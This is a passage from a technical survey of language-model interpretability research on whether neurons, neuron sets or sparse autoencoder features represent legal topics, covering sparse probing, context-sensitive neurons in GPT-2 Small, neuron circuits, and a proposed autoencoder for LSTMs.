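| Model | Units or neurons |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues | 1,300 |
| Pythia 70M | 12,288 |
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 524,288 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,114,112 |

### Neurons for a whole passage and neurons for a phrase

In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported a search for more than 100 features in seven models from Pythia, a family of open transformers. The search used sparse probing, which trains a classifier on at most k neurons. When k is 1, this method finds the single neuron that best predicts a label.

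Some labels, such as language or source, applied to whole passages. For these, the researchers averaged each neuron's values over the passage before training the probe. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, or a neuron for a legal topic from one for common legal words, so they then examined the values at individual tokens. They describe in detail one neuron that responds to French, one that responds to code in the programming language Go, and one that responds to US patent documents. The Go neuron was active at the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so it was responding to the context and not just the word.

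The patent neuron is the closest of the three to law. But patents have a distinctive vocabulary and layout as well as a legal purpose, and the neuron could be responding to any of these. The sources that the probes had to recognise also included FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions.

"Trial court" was one of 21 two-word phrases for which the researchers looked for neurons that responded to the whole phrase but not to either word in other combinations. For every phrase, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. In a wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding several of them together could resolve the ambiguity, so a legal phrase can be easy to detect even when no neuron is devoted to it. For "social security", the sum of three neurons separated the phrase from nearly everything else.

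The paper suggests that passage-level features are more likely to get their own neurons because they affect many predictions, while phrases suit superposition because only one can occur at a given position. Law could fit either group, since it can be the topic of a passage, like French, but is also a collection of terms, like the phrases.

Labels based on probes can be too narrow. Researchers used probes to find neurons that responded to the names of athletes in a particular sport. When they averaged each neuron's response to every token, most of the neurons turned out to follow the sport in general, and the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to follow Canada. A probe trained on judges' names could similarly mislabel a neuron that follows courts or one country's institutions.

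Removing a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the same pattern holds for LSTMs, a single unit could matter a great deal in one with 1,300 units. But some features had their own neurons only in the larger models, so a small LSTM might not have a separate unit for law.

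The phrase experiments compared individual neurons with random mixtures of neurons, a comparison that LSTM studies lack. The individual neurons identified the phrases better, unlike in the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues. That experiment used the output of a whole layer, where no activation function acts on each value separately. LSTM units have separate gates, so they are closer to the Pythia neurons in this respect.

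### Six neurons for different parts of law

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose inputs depend on the general content of the surrounding text. Gibson calculated from the model's weights how much each vocabulary token would raise or lower a neuron's input, instead of searching a corpus for passages that excite the neuron.

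The calculation uses six of the layer's attention heads, the components that each compute one weighted average of earlier positions. These six spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which words they read. Attention normally divides the weight of each word by a total over all the words in the text, which makes every word's effect depend on the others. In these heads the total varies little from text to text, so Gibson measured it on one "calibration text" and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined input to neuron j is then approximately:

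$$I_j \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,k_j(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of position i, and the weights add up to 1. The contribution $k_j(x_i)$ is the amount by which the token $x_i$ pushes the neuron up or down. Gibson kept the neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a contribution larger than 5. A language model, DeepSeek R1, then wrote a label for each neuron from its top 50 tokens. Six of the labels concern law or subjects close to it:

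| Neuron | Machine-written label | Examples from the top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1591 | Legal Proceedings | "Court", "attorney", "Judge", "defendant", "Senate" |
| 2282 | Legal Statutes | "shall", "subsection", "pursuant", "unlawful" |
| 2396 | Constitutional Law | "Constitution", "counsel", "judgment", "argues" |
| 2920 | Legal and Regulatory Language | "subsection", "hereby", "Shares", "Sponsor" |
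| 813 | Legislative Processes and Lawmaking | "bill", "Congress", "repeal", "amendment" |
| 198 | Law Enforcement | "suspect", "arrested", "bail", "felony" |

These neurons differ by the kind of legal document they follow as much as by meaning. Neuron 2282 seems to follow the wording of statutes and neuron 198 the wording of crime reports. Neuron 2920 shares 29 of its top 50 tokens with neuron 2282, but "Shares" and "Sponsor" suggest financial filings. Neuron 1591 comes closest to the invented legal unit, though its list also contains "Senator", "Commissioner" and "taxpayer". Telling whether it follows law or public institutions would require a comparison with government text, like the one described for LSTMs.

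The labels are only rough guides. Neuron 1797 is labeled "Legal and Historical Language", but its tokens include "thy", "unto", "sacred" and "Pope", which suggest old religious writing more than law. DeepSeek R1 received only lists of tokens, without the passages they came from. It was also told to leave out neurons whose lists contained too many meaningless fragments, so the published set makes the layer look more coherent than it is.

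To test the approximation, Gibson put the token "the" at the current position, so that any legal signal had to come from the surrounding text. Across 1,000 web texts, the estimated and true inputs from the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95. The estimates were less accurate for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual number of common function words. The test supports the formula, but it doesn't check the labels or show that the neurons help the model predict legal words.

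The heads are in the first layer, so they process "court" before the model has combined it with any other word. "Court" therefore contributes the same amount to the neuron's input in a trial report as in a tennis report. Suppose that all positions in a 100-token passage have equal weight and that each legal token contributes 6. Ten legal tokens in a trial report then give an input of 0.60, while two uses of "court" in a tennis report give 0.12. The neuron can respond differently to the two topics without distinguishing the two meanings of "court".

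An LSTM unit could hold a very similar quantity. If its forget gate has a constant value f and each word x adds a fixed amount a(x), its cell state after n words, starting from zero, is:

$$c_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f^{\,n-i}\,a(x_i)$$

Both formulas add up contributions from individual words, giving less weight to distant ones. The legal neurons in GPT-2 Small are therefore some evidence that next-word training can favour such a total, but they don't show that an LSTM would keep it in one unit. The LSTM also has to carry the total through every intervening word, while the transformer can recalculate it from the text.

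### Sets of neurons instead of single ones

GPT-2 Small has at least four neurons for law in one layer, so it may be more useful to ask how many neurons a model needs for a given behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B using subject–verb agreement, the task that revealed the number units in LSTMs. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average values.

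They scored each set of neurons, C, by its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

m is the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the chosen neurons are enough to reproduce the model's usual preference. On 40 new pairs per sentence type, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two) had a faithfulness close to 1, and fixing those neurons removed nearly all of the preference.

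This count can't be compared directly with the two number units in the Wikipedia LSTM, because Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose removal did serious damage, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for a set that could do the task without the other units. An LSTM might also need many more than two units by the second standard.

The choice of values mattered even more. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many values when they used the output of the feed-forward block instead of the values inside it. The output mixes the neurons, so its individual values have no special role. The same is true of the compressed LSTM values that Derby and colleagues studied.

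Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, tested sets of neurons for topics as well as for abstract patterns. An "archetype" in this work is a pattern that occurs in many fields, such as a tipping point. The main experiment used Qwen3.8-27B and had three steps:

1. Give the model a short text and ask it to name the pattern and the subject.
2. Set the neurons for the pattern to zero in every layer, throughout the text and the answer, and ask again.
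3. Repeat the test with the neurons for the subject, and with random neurons.

Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 percent of the model. For a text about an ecosystem's collapse, the unchanged model's answer was a critical transition and ecosystem resilience. Removing the tipping-point neurons changed the concept to the Dunning–Kruger effect, which is about people overestimating their own ability, but the subject was still ecology. Removing the ecology neurons changed the subject to biophysics, but the concept was still a critical phenomenon. Removing random neurons changed neither the concept nor the subject.

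No text had law as its subject. The closest was a text about a deadlocked legislature, which it compared to grains jamming together. When Nordfors removed the neurons for politics and society, the model gave the physics of solids as the subject and described the text as using "legal metaphors". Some information about law may have remained after the removal, but a single answer is weak evidence of that.

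Very few neurons in these sets belonged to only one topic or pattern. Nordfors describes one unusually specialised neuron in layer 22 that responds mostly to tipping points and slightly to ecology and thermodynamics. The combination of neurons distinguished a topic from a pattern. This favours removing an LSTM's units in groups. Four percent of the Wikipedia LSTM would be 52 units, although nothing suggests that the right share is the same in both kinds of model.

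The experiment shows that such a separation is possible, but not how common it is. Nordfors wrote the test texts and chose the published examples from a larger set. Removing a pattern's neurons usually removed the pattern, but it left the subject intact less often. Nordfors didn't disclose how neurons were assigned to topics, so other researchers can test the released sets but can't build a legal set the same way. The random sets were at least as large in each layer, but sets of equally active neurons would have been a fairer comparison. Removing the neurons for a different archetype was a better control, and it left the original pattern in place on ten English texts.

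### Sparse autoencoder features for law

Because neurons often combine several topics, many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a vector of the model's activity from a small number of active parts. In a common version, it works as follows:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+d\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k f_k v_k$$

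The vector x comes from the language model, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. W, b and d are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature k has an activation $f_k$ and a direction $v_k$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations, so most activations are zero at any given word. A feature differs from a neuron because its direction can combine hundreds of neurons or other values.

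Neuronpedia's public pages for GPT-2 Small include separate features for the word "legal", for "Court", and for legal entities and cases. These range from a single word to something closer to a semantic category. As with the "Court" entry described earlier, a feature's top examples may not show whether it follows a word or its meaning. Legal entities and cases also tend to appear in legal passages, so the feature for them could partly follow the topic.

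The labels on these pages are machine-written. A language model usually receives the passages that most activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) review this method in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and note that the descriptions are often too broad and can change with the prompt. Researchers can check a description by having another model use it to predict the activations. When they did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score can mean that the description is poor or that the neuron has no simple description.

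The level of detail also depends on the size of the autoencoder. A small one might have a single feature for law, while a larger one might have separate features for statutes, judgments and contracts. The penalty on activations helps explain this, which is called feature splitting. Suppose the model represents "Court" in a ruling as the sum of two directions, one for law and one for the word, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Two features need a total activation of 2, but a single feature along the combined direction needs only √2, or about 1.41. If the autoencoder has room for this extra feature, adding it lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

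The broad legal feature may then stay off at "Court", because the narrower feature already accounts for the legal part. This effect, called absorption, leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks like a category, and a list of its top passages would not reveal them. Arora and colleagues returned to neurons partly because of splitting and absorption. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that neurons can show something similar as models grow, with a larger model perhaps replacing one neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting.

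The three legal features in GPT-2 Small are directions that helped an autoencoder of a certain size reconstruct the model's activations. They don't show that the model itself divides law into three parts.

### An autoencoder for an LSTM

No one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on an LSTM language model. Training one would take fairly little compute. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for comparison had eight features for each value in the input vector, and the same ratio would give 5,200 features for a layer of 650 units.

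The result could help settle whether the legal topic has its own unit. If a legal feature's direction of length 1 lies along a single unit, that unit accounts for all of its squared length. If the direction is spread equally over sixteen units, as in the dropout example, each unit has a weight of 0.25 and accounts for only 6.25 percent of the squared length. A researcher would need to repeat the measurement with autoencoders of several sizes, because splitting could make the legal direction look narrower than it is, and to train separate autoencoders for the cell state and hidden state.
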